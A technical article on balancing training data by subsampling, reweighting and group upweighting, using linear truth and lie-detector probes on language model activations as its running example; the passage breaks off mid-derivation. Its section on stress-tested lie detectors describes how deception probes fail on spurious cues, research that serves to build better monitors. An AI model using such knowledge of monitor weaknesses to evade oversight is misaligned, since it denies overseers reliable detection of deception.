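# Subsampling, reweighting and group upweighting for balanced training sets

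## Groups, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers use probes to find out whether a network represents some property, and to monitor it for that property. In AI safety work, the property is often truth or deception. For example, a probe can take a language model's activations as it processes a statement and estimate whether the statement is true.

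A probe learns whatever feature separates the labelled examples in its training set, which may not be the property it was meant to detect. If nearly all the true statements are short and the false ones are longer, sentence length will separate them almost as well as truth does. Subsampling, reweighting and group upweighting are ways of balancing a training set so that such a feature is no longer useful. Subsampling discards examples from over-represented groups, reweighting weights each example by how rare its group is, and group upweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on rare groups by a factor that the experimenter tunes. Most research on these methods concerns image and text classifiers.

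### A truth probe that reads grammar

Suppose someone wants a linear probe for whether a statement is true and trains it on 1,000 labelled statements. The statements differ in polarity, the grammatical category that separates affirmative sentences from negated ones. In this training set polarity and truth go together:

| Label | Polarity | Example | Training statements | Accuracy of a probe that reads only polarity |
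|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Affirmative | The city of Bhopal is in India. | 450 | 100% |
| True | Negated | The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". | 50 | 0% |
| False | Affirmative | The giant anteater is a fish. | 50 | 0% |
| False | Negated | The city of Bhopal is not in India. | 450 | 100% |

Polarity is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the probe is meant to detect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so the table has four groups. The two with 450 statements are the majority groups, and the two with 50 are the minority groups.

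The set has 500 true and 500 false statements, and 500 affirmative and 500 negated ones, so counting each attribute separately would not reveal that their combinations are imbalanced. Class balancing evens out only the labels, which are already balanced, so it would change nothing. The concept probes in *Probing the Probes* had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and they often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious features.

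A probe that labels every affirmative statement true and every negated one false gets 900 of the 1,000 right, an average accuracy of 90%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single group, is 0%. On new statements split equally among the four groups it would score 50%, no better than chance, and if the proportions were reversed it would score 10%.

Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same property for losses, where the worst loss over all mixtures equals the loss of the worst single group. Later work on these benchmarks largely adopts the paper's setup. The bound holds only when the proportions of the groups change. Accuracy can still fall below it on statements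 about a new topic or in another language.

### Plain training

A linear probe multiplies an activation vector $a$ by a weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and classifies a statement as true when the score $s = w \cdot a + b$ is positive. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and assigns each example the loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The loss is almost zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Most implementations add an $\ell_2$ penalty, a multiple of the squared length of $w$, which keeps the weights small.

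Plain training minimizes the average loss with every example counted once. The literature calls it empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Sorted by group, the average loss in the truth example is

$$0.45\,L_{\text{true, aff.}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{true, neg.}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{false, aff.}} + 0.45\,L_{\text{false, neg.}}$$

where each $L$ is the mean loss inside one group. The best a polarity-only probe can do is to be 90% confident each time. It then pays 0.105 on each of the 900 majority statements and 2.303 on each of the 100 others, which averages 0.325. Guessing at random costs 0.693, so plain training rates polarity as a good feature. If the four groups counted equally, the same probe would average 1.204 and do worse than guessing.

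The skew alone does not explain why training would settle on polarity, because a probe that read truth perfectly would have an even lower loss. How easily each feature can be read also matters. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the $\ell_2$ penalty is weaker along directions in which the activations vary a lot. If negation shifts the activations strongly and truth shifts them weakly, a small weight on polarity affects the probe's output as much as a large weight on truth.

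High dimensionality makes the problem worse. Activations in LLaMA3-8B, an open language model from Meta, have 4,096 dimensions, whereas the six affirmative topic sets assembled to study truth probes in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) hold between 164 and 1,496 statements each. With more dimensions than examples, the training data are generally separable, meaning that a linear classifier can fit them without error whatever the labels are. A probe could use polarity for the 900 majority statements and the remaining dimensions to fit the 100 exceptions one by one. It would score 100% on every group in training and fail on new minority statements. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this memorizing the minority; its synthetic data have four groups and the same 90-to-10 split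 as the truth example.

### Whether truth probes fail this way

The truth example is invented, but real probes have also failed because of polarity. As Bürger and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones. Two of the four groups, true negated statements and false negated statements, were empty in that training set.

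Bürger and colleagues explain this by approximating the activation of a statement as a topic average plus $\tau t_G + \tau p\, t_P$, where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are two directions in activation space. If every training statement is affirmative, $p$ is always $+1$, the two terms merge into $\tau(t_G + t_P)$, and the two directions can't be distinguished from the data. On negated statements the sum becomes $\tau(t_G - t_P)$, so a probe fitted to the first sum can misclassify them. Adding negated statements to the training set restored generalization. The truth example differs somewhat from this case in that all four groups have members, but polarity alone predicts the label.

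Not every study finds this weakness. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) negated the statements in a true-false dataset and found no change in the AUC of linear and non-linear probes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tests probes on medical question answering, reports that negation does cause failures. Whether negation misleads a given probe probably depends on its training data, so neither result is enough to tell whether a new probe will have the problem.

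Recent evidence is stronger for other spurious features. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight published linear probes for truth, lying or deception on three test sets in which truth conflicts with another concept. In one, the model gets a sum such as 7+6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets; the correct answer breaks the instruction and the wrong answer follows it. Another uses wrongly answered examples earlier in the prompt to make the false answer more likely. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. The probes differed mainly in the composition of their training data, and the paper recommends training data that decorrelate truth from such concepts.

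### The four standard benchmarks

Research on balancing has mostly used four public datasets with known groups.

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender.
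- CivilComments consists of online comments, labelled toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as race, gender or religion.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") in the second sentence.

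The training counts below come from Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature, first value | Spurious feature, second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land background: 3,498 | Water background: 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | Land background: 56 | Water background: 1,057 |
| CelebA | Not blond | Female: 71,629 | Male: 66,874 |
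| CelebA | Blond | Female: 22,880 | Male: 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | No identity: 148,186 | Identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | No identity: 12,731 | Identity: 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | No negation: 57,498 | Negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | No negation: 67,376 | Negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | Neither | No negation: 66,630 | Negation: 1,992 |

Two papers print the table's four Waterbirds numbers with the bird labels swapped: *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The people who built the dataset label the 56-image group as waterbirds on land, as the table does.

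Only Waterbirds closely resembles the truth example. A classifier that used only the background would label 95.0% of its training images correctly. On CelebA, gender alone doesn't help predict the label, because most men and most women are not blond. The best gender-only rule is to always answer "not blond", which scores 85.1%. Similarly, always answering "not toxic" on CivilComments is right 88.7% of the time. Both datasets have a spurious feature and a shortage of one label, so class balancing can help there even though it is useless in the truth example. MultiNLI has nearly equal labels, and a negation-only rule reaches 38.1%, against 33.4% for always giving the most common answer. Negation matters in that dataset because of its effect on a few small groups.

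The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shows up on the benchmarks too. Sagawa and colleagues trained whole networks with plain training, using a ResNet-50 (a standard image model) on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT (a text model) on MultiNLI. Average and worst-group test accuracy were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Each network had fitted at least 99.9% of its worst group in training, so the failure was visible only on held-out examples.

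Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than average accuracy because it depends on the smallest groups. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so one misclassified photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Refitting a last layer is fitting a probe

A neural network classifier can be split into two parts. The layers before the final one turn an input $x$ into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and the final layer computes a linear score from it, $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$. Last-layer retraining freezes the earlier layers, records $\phi(x)$ for a set of labelled examples, and fits $w$ and $b$ from scratch. If we write $a$ for $\phi(x)$, these are the equations of the truth probe. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the step as amounting to logistic regression, and Holstege and colleagues call the refitted layers linear probes and test them on three of the four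 benchmarks.

The refit can only use information that the frozen features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds stood on a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds but still relied on the background to classify ordinary images. The researchers could not recover the real feature with high accuracy when the spurious feature matched the label perfectly and was much simpler, as with a handwritten digit (spurious) above a picture of a car or truck (real).

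So benchmark results for refitted last layers carry over to probes more directly than results for whole networks, whose features change as the balancing takes effect. But the benchmarks differ from typical probing in several ways. The ResNet-50 or BERT has already been trained on the labels that the last layer will predict, which pushes its features towards the task. A language model has not been trained on the probe's labels, and the probe often reads a middle layer. Bürger and colleagues, for example, used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

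The truth example also has less data relative to its dimensions, with about four dimensions for each statement. CelebA has about 80 training images for each of the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 passes to its last layer. Waterbirds is closest to probing conditions, since Hill and colleagues refit the last layer on a fifth of its training images, or roughly 960.

Probe builders often have the advantage of writing their own data. Bürger and colleagues produced negated statements by inserting the word "not" into affirmative ones, whereas researchers can't produce more CelebA images of blond men on demand. But probe builders may not know which spurious feature to look for, while the benchmarks specify it in advance.

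Some probing datasets also have groups with no members. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in the training data of several earlier lie detectors, the system prompt (the standing instruction given to the model) predicts the label perfectly, because one prompt asks for honesty and another for deception. Discarding or weighting examples cannot balance an empty group, so the only remedy is to collect or write examples for it.

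## Three ways to balance and what each costs in data

Balancing requires a group label for every training example and at least one example in every group. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $G$ the number of groups, $n_g$ the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ the mean loss inside it. Plain training minimizes $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Full balancing counts every group equally:

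$$L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g$$

Subsampling and reweighting minimize this loss in different ways. Group upweighting gives the same loss at one value of its tunable factor.

### Subsampling

In the truth example, with groups of 450, 50, 50 and 450 statements, subsampling goes as follows.

1. Find the size of the smallest group, here 50.
2. Keep every example in the groups of that size.
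3. From each larger group, draw 50 examples at random without replacement and discard the others.
4. Fit the probe to the remaining 200 statements by plain training.

In general, subsampling keeps $G \cdot n_{\min}$ examples, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues draw the subsample once, before training starts. Polarity no longer predicts the label in the 200 remaining statements, since a polarity-only rule gets exactly half of them right. But subsampling discards 800 statements, which leaves a probe on LLaMA3-8B with about 20 dimensions per statement instead of about four.

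### Reweighting and upsampling

Reweighting keeps all the data and multiplies each example's loss by its group's target share divided by its training share. The target share is $1/G$ and the training share is $n_g/n$, so the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{1/G}{n_g/n} = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

A majority statement in the truth example has a weight of $1000/(4 \cdot 450) \approx 0.56$, and a minority statement has a weight of $1000/(4 \cdot 50) = 5$, so nine majority statements count as much as one minority statement. Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, describes the same formula, with classes in place of groups, as the usual choice in packages such as the Python library scikit-learn. The weights in the truth example have to be computed from groups, because class weights would all equal 1.

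The weights add up to $n$, so the $\ell_2$ penalty is as strong relative to the data as in plain training. Hill and colleagues use another convention for classes, giving the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller one the ratio of the larger size to the smaller. For the truth example, the weights would be 1 and 9, which are 1.8 times as large as 0.56 and 5. With the same penalty coefficient, the probe would therefore be regularized 1.8 times more weakly.

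Upsampling leaves the loss alone and changes how often training visits each example. Each draw picks a group at random, all groups being equally likely, and then picks an example from that group, with repetition. A given example in group $g$ comes up with probability $1/(G n_g)$. Over 1,000 draws, a minority statement in the truth example appears five times on average and a majority statement 0.56 times, which are the same numbers as the weights. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $g(i)$ its group, then

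$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n}{G\,n_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g \;=\; \sum_i \frac{1}{G\,n_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i$$

The left side is the reweighted loss and the right side is the expected loss of one upsampled draw, so the two methods have the same expected objective. The names vary across papers. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, for example, use "reweighting" for changing the sampling probabilities, which is upsampling in the sense used here.

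Upsampling and reweighting can still behave differently when training uses small random batches. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the variance of the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. If a group has target share $a$ and training share $f$, its squared gradient is multiplied by $a$ in the variance under upsampling and by $a^2/f$ under reweighting. For a minority group in the truth example, the factors are 0.25 and 1.25. The factor is larger under reweighting because batches rarely include a minority statement, and each one that appears causes a large step.

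They illustrated this with a one-parameter loss that has two minima, a group that makes up 10% of the data but has a target share of 60%, and a learning rate of 0.5. Reweighted training left the better minimum for the worse one after a few steps, while resampled training stayed at the better minimum. Linear probes mostly avoid the problem because logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty has a single minimum, and a solver that uses the whole training set at every step has no batch noise. Reweighting is therefore the simpler choice for linear probes. Batch noise matters more when training a whole network.

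### Group upweighting

Group upweighting also multiplies losses, but the multiplier doesn't come from the group counts. The experimenter chooses several candidate factors $\lambda$, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{majority}} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{minority}} \ell_i\right)$$

for each of them, and keeps the classifier with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. In the truth example $\lambda = 1$ is plain training and $\lambda = 9$ is full balance.

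The factor can also adapt during training. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks, minimizes the largest group loss, $\max_g L_g$, instead of an average. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards the groups with high current loss. Group size enters only through an optional adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $C$ is a tuned constant. The adjustment is used because models generalize worse on small groups. In a regularized network trained on Waterbirds with group DRO, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 percentage points on the smallest group and by 1.0 on the largest.

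### Effective sample size

Reweighting discards nothing, but a thousand unequally weighted examples are not as informative as a thousand equal ones. Suppose the losses $\ell_i$ are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their weighted average is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

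An ordinary average of $N$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on weighting small and imbalanced datasets, traces the formula to survey sampling and importance sampling. With balanced weights the numerator is $n^2$ and the denominator is $\sum_g n_g \cdot n^2/(G^2 n_g^2)$, so

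$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

For the truth example this is $16/(2/450 + 2/50) = 360$. Reweighting the 1,000 statements gives an average as precise as one from 360 equally weighted statements, while subsampling keeps only 200.

The same calculation for Waterbirds uses the group sizes given earlier (3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images), which *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also list. The weights range from 0.34 for landbirds on land to 21.4 for waterbirds on land, and the effective size is 652. Subsampling keeps 224 images.

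| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Kept by subsampling | Effective size under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth example | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 360 |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 224 | 652 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 5,548 | 20,200 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 | 50,924 | 105,000 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 9,126 | 27,800 |

The advantage of reweighting has a ceiling. The sum $\sum_g 1/n_g$ includes the term $1/n_{\min}$ and all its other terms are positive, so it is larger than $1/n_{\min}$. Therefore

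$$N_{\text{eff}} < G^2\, n_{\min} = G \cdot (G\, n_{\min})$$

and the effective size is always less than $G$ times the size of the subsample. It is also never smaller than the subsample, because no term in the sum exceeds $1/n_{\min}$. With four groups, reweighting is worth between one and four subsamples. The table's ratios run from 1.8 for the truth example to 3.6 for CelebA.

Collecting more majority data does little to raise the effective size. In the truth example, the effective size would rise only from 360 to 400 if the two majority groups grew without limit. Adding 50 statements to each minority group would raise it to 655.

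Group upweighting has an effective size too, which depends on the factor:

| Factor $\lambda$ in the truth example | Minority share of total weight | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain training) | 10% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 800 |
| 9 (full balance) | 50% | 360 |
| 20 | 69% | 206 |

A factor below 9 improves precision but leaves some imbalance, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how small the minority groups are.

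These numbers describe the precision of an average loss, but fitting a probe involves more than estimating an average. In linear regression, at least, the error also depends directly on the effective size. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of a weighted regression on two groups that share their slopes but have different intercepts. With $d$ features and balanced weights, the variance part of this error is $\sigma^2 (d+1)/N_{\text{eff}}$, the textbook expression with the effective size in place of $n$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcome. The approximation assumes that $n$ is large, so it is a rough guide at best for a probe with more dimensions than examples.

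The effective size also doesn't show which groups gain precision. Both methods estimate the loss on true negated statements from the same 50 examples. Reweighting is more precise only because it estimates the loss on each majority group from 450 statements. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) points out that the effective sizes of parts of a dataset need not add up to the effective size of the whole. In the truth example, weights are equal within each group, so the four groups have effective sizes of 450, 50, 50 and 450. These add up to 1,000, while the effective size of the whole dataset is 360.

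All of this assumes that the weights change the fitted classifier as intended. According to Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reweighting is more efficient when a model has fewer parameters than examples, but it may not help minority groups when the model has more. Weights can lose their effect when the data is separable, as it is for a truth probe with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 statements.

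### What the discarded data were worth

There is a theoretical argument that the data discarded by subsampling are worth little. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) study how well any algorithm could do with $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority and $n_{\min}$ minority examples if the test data contain the two groups in equal numbers. They measure excess risk, the test error minus the error of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is the amount that even the best algorithm can't avoid on the distribution that is hardest for it.

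Their setting has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, two labels, and a learner that knows which group each training example belongs to. The main assumption is that the relevant probabilities are 1-Lipschitz, meaning they can't change faster than $x$ does. Nothing else restricts their shape, which is what "nonparametric" means.

In the simplest case, the groups are two classes, one of them rare. Chatterji and colleagues prove that the minimax excess risk is at least $\frac{1}{600}\, n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, which doesn't depend on $n_{\text{maj}}$. To classify a point, a learner must judge which class is denser there. Unlimited majority data would determine the majority density exactly, but the learner would still have to estimate the minority density from $n_{\min}$ examples, and the error in that estimate would limit the accuracy of the comparison.

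They then show that a simple method reaches the same rate. It subsamples the majority class, divides the range of $x$ into $K$ bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. Wide bins average over changes in the densities, which adds an error of order $1/K$. Narrow bins hold few examples, which adds noise of order $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. The two are equal when $K$ is about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$, and the error is then of order $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it uses all the majority data.

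The theorem shows how the lower bound on error scales with the amount of data. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and no amount of majority data will halve it. The theorem does not predict the accuracy to expect, since with 50 minority examples the bound is below 0.05 percentage points of error.

Majority data can help if the groups overlap. Chatterji and colleagues also treat two groups that differ in where their examples lie but share the same relation between $x$ and the label. They define the overlap $\tau$ as 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, so that $\tau$ is 0 for groups that occupy separate regions and 1 for identical ones. The lower bound becomes

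$$\frac{1}{200\left(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\right)^{1/3}}$$

If one group lies entirely in the left half of the range and the other in the right half, majority examples on the left give almost no information about labels on the right, and the bound depends only on $n_{\min}$. With 100 minority and 900 majority examples, the expression in the inner brackets is 200 (the size of the subsample) at $\tau = 0$, 600 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 1,000 at $\tau = 1$. Majority data start to matter once $\tau$ is well above $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is 0.11 here. The guarantee for subsampling doesn't improve with overlap, so a better method could exist when groups overlap substantially.

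The theorem may not carry over to linear probes. Its proof relies on distributions with many small bumps, each of which a learner has to discover separately, while a linear probe assumes far more structure, a single direction for the whole space. If the same direction separates true from false statements in every group, majority statements help to locate it. Chatterji and colleagues leave open the possibility that algorithms could beat subsampling by using structure beyond smoothness. The theorem is a good reason not to expect much from clever reweighting schemes in general, but it doesn't show that the 800 discarded statements were useless to a linear probe.

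Their experiment with whole networks agrees with the theory. They trained convolutional networks with weighted losses to tell cats from dogs, starting from 2,500 cat and 500 dog photographs. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cat photographs left it unchanged or lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone.

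Work on ordinary logistic regression supports the same conclusion, with a qualification. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) observes that in imbalanced data the number of rare examples mostly determines the statistical noise, while the total number of examples determines how much computation is needed. In the experiments of *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020), estimates from a subsample were almost as good as those from the full data once it kept more than a tenth of the common class. But when the rare class is very rare, a tenth of the common class is usually still larger than the whole rare class. Subsampling to the smallest group keeps only as many common examples as rare ones, so it loses more precision.

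### Labels, computing time and the random draw

To balance groups, the methods generally need group labels on the training examples. These labels can be easy to get for probes, because a researcher who negates statements by inserting "not" knows the polarity of each one. Last-layer retraining on a held-out set needs labels only for that set. Just Train Twice, a form of upweighting that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested, doesn't use group labels in training. It trains a network briefly, treats the examples the network gets wrong as the likely minority, and trains again on a dataset that repeats those examples a tuned number of times.

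Group labels are harder to do without when choosing among trained models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained whole networks and selected settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, instead of worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling and 17.2 for upsampling. So a small number of group labels may be more useful for validation than for training.

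Subsampling is the fastest method. In one study, training a network took 5 minutes per pass through the data with group subsampling, 33 with upsampling, and 39 with plain training or group DRO. Group upweighting takes a full training run for each upweighting factor tried. A linear probe on stored activations trains so quickly that these differences rarely matter.

Only subsampling has the drawback that its result depends on which majority examples are kept. In the truth example, each majority statement has a one-in-nine chance of being kept, and another random seed would produce a different probe. This didn't appear as extra noise in the benchmarks, however. Over five runs, which also varied the data order and the starting weights, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was smaller for subsampling than for upsampling on three of the four datasets. Those runs fine-tuned pretrained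 networks, so a probe fitted from scratch to 200 statements could well be less stable.

### Averaging over several subsamples

Under-bagging recovers some of the discarded data by drawing several subsamples, fitting a probe to each and averaging the probes' scores. One version, which the survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) calls Exactly Balanced Bagging, keeps all the minority examples in every subsample and redraws only the majority ones. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) applies under-bagging to classifiers that label an example by a vote among its closest training examples. Holstege and colleagues describe deep feature reweighting, the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, as an ensemble of models fitted to subsamples.

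For linear probes the average costs nothing extra at the time of use. If probe $k$ has weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k \cdot a + b_k) = \bar{w} \cdot a + \bar{b}$$

so the ensemble is itself one linear probe, with the averaged weights $\bar w$ and the averaged constant $\bar b$.

If we average the balanced loss over $K$ independent subsamples of the truth example, each majority group's mean has variance $\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{450} + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{50} - \frac{1}{450}\right)\right]$, so its effective size rises from 50 toward 450 as $K$ grows. The variance for each minority group stays at $\sigma^2/50$ because every subsample contains the same minority statements.

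| Number of subsamples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 200 | 257 | 310 | 333 | 346 | 360 |

Averaging over repeated subsamples therefore raises the effective sample size from that of subsampling toward that of reweighting, and ten draws give most of the increase. The calculation is exact for an average loss but only suggestive for fitted probes.

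Takahashi analysed the fitted classifiers themselves, for linear classifiers and class imbalance, in the limit where the dimension and the number of examples grow together. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations matched it closely. In his model the two classes are clouds of points centred at opposite positions. The score of a new input, averaged over $K$ subsamples, behaves like

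$$B \pm m + \sqrt{q}\,\xi + \sqrt{v/K}\,\eta$$

where $B$ is the probe's constant, $m$ measures how well the weights line up with the class centres, and $\xi$ and $\eta$ are independent noise terms. The term with $v$ comes from the random draw and shrinks as $K$ grows. The term with $q$ is common to all the subsamples, so averaging can't remove it. Ten subsamples eliminate 90% of the variance that averaging can eliminate, for ten times the computation.

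He found that under-bagging keeps improving as majority data are added with the minority fixed, while the performance of a classifier trained on a single subsample stays flat. This differs from the minimax theorem's conclusion because the two class centres mirror each other in his model, so majority examples also help to locate the minority's centre. The gain from averaging was largest when the minority class was small.

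Weighting did about as well as under-bagging in this model, but only after tuning. With the weights and penalty optimized, their F-measures (here the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two classes) differed by about 1%. With the standard weights $n/(G n_g)$, weighting did much worse than under-bagging when the minority was small and the majority large. Takahashi found the same pattern on real images, fitting logistic regression to the 784 pixels of 50 T-shirts and between 51 and 3,000 shirts. He tuned the weights on 400 validation images, eight times the number of T-shirts in the training set. Under-bagging needed no such tuning, a considerable advantage when minority examples are scarce.

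## Why weights can lose their effect and how regularization restores it

Weights of 0.56 and 5 give the four groups of the truth example equal influence on the average loss, but not necessarily on the fitted probe. If the training data are separable, as they normally are in the truth example, weighted and unweighted probes can end up with the same boundary. Whether they do depends mostly on the regularization penalty and on how long training runs.

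### Why the boundary ignores the weights

The margin of example $i$ is $m_i = y_i(w \cdot a_i + b)$, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. On separable data, some probe makes every margin positive. Doubling that probe's $w$ and $b$ does not move the boundary, but it doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every example. The total loss therefore has no minimum. Without a penalty, gradient descent increases the norm of $w$ indefinitely, while the direction of $w$ converges.

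The examples nearest the boundary determine that direction. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Suppose two statements have margins of 1 and 1.1, and training scales the probe up by a factor of 100. Their losses become $e^{-100}$ and $e^{-110}$, so the nearer statement contributes about 22,000 times as much. Further training turns the boundary away from the nearest examples, because almost all the remaining loss comes from them. The boundary converges to the max-margin classifier, the separating boundary that lies farthest from the nearest training examples.

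A weight $\omega_i$ on an example can't change this limit. If $c$ is the factor by which training has scaled up the probe, then

$$\omega_i\, e^{-c\,m_i} = e^{-c\,\left(m_i - \ln(\omega_i)/c\right)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln(\omega_i)/c$ from the margin. A weight of 9 subtracts 2.2 when $c = 1$ and 0.022 when $c = 100$. The effect vanishes as the probe grows.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 9 is the same as putting nine copies of it in the training set. The copies are all at the same point, so they don't change the distance from any boundary to the nearest example, and the max-margin classifier stays the same. Wang and colleagues credit the convergence result to Soudry and colleagues, and its extension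 to arbitrary positive weights to later work.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two coordinates, one for truth and one for polarity. The groups have their usual sizes, but each majority group contains one outlier, a statement whose truth coordinate is 0.

| Group | Statements | Truth coordinate | Polarity coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 449 | 2 | 1 |
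| True, affirmative (outlier) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True, negated | 50 | 2 | −1 |
| False, affirmative | 50 | −2 | 1 |
| False, negated | 449 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated (outlier) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The max-margin classifier has the shortest $w$ for which every margin is at least 1. Only polarity separates the two outliers, so the polarity coefficient must be at least 1. For the minority statements, twice the truth coefficient minus the polarity coefficient must be at least 1, so the truth coefficient must also be at least 1. The shortest $w$ is therefore $(1, 1)$, with $b = 0$. Because of two statements in a thousand, the probe relies on polarity as much as on truth. It would score a new true negated statement at $(0.8, -1)$ as $-0.2$ and classify it as false. The example weights do not enter this calculation.

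Subsampling can change the classifier only by deleting the outliers, since deleting other majority statements has no effect. Each outlier has a one-in-nine chance of staying in the subsample. With probability 79% both are deleted, and the max-margin classifier becomes $w = (0.5, 0)$, which ignores polarity and classifies the new statement correctly. With probability 20% one outlier remains. The classifier still ignores polarity, but its boundary shifts to a truth coordinate of $-1$ or $+1$, so it misclassifies more statements of one label. In the remaining 1% of draws both outliers stay and the classifier doesn't change.

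A penalty restores the influence of the weights by stopping $w$ from growing. Let the probe minimize

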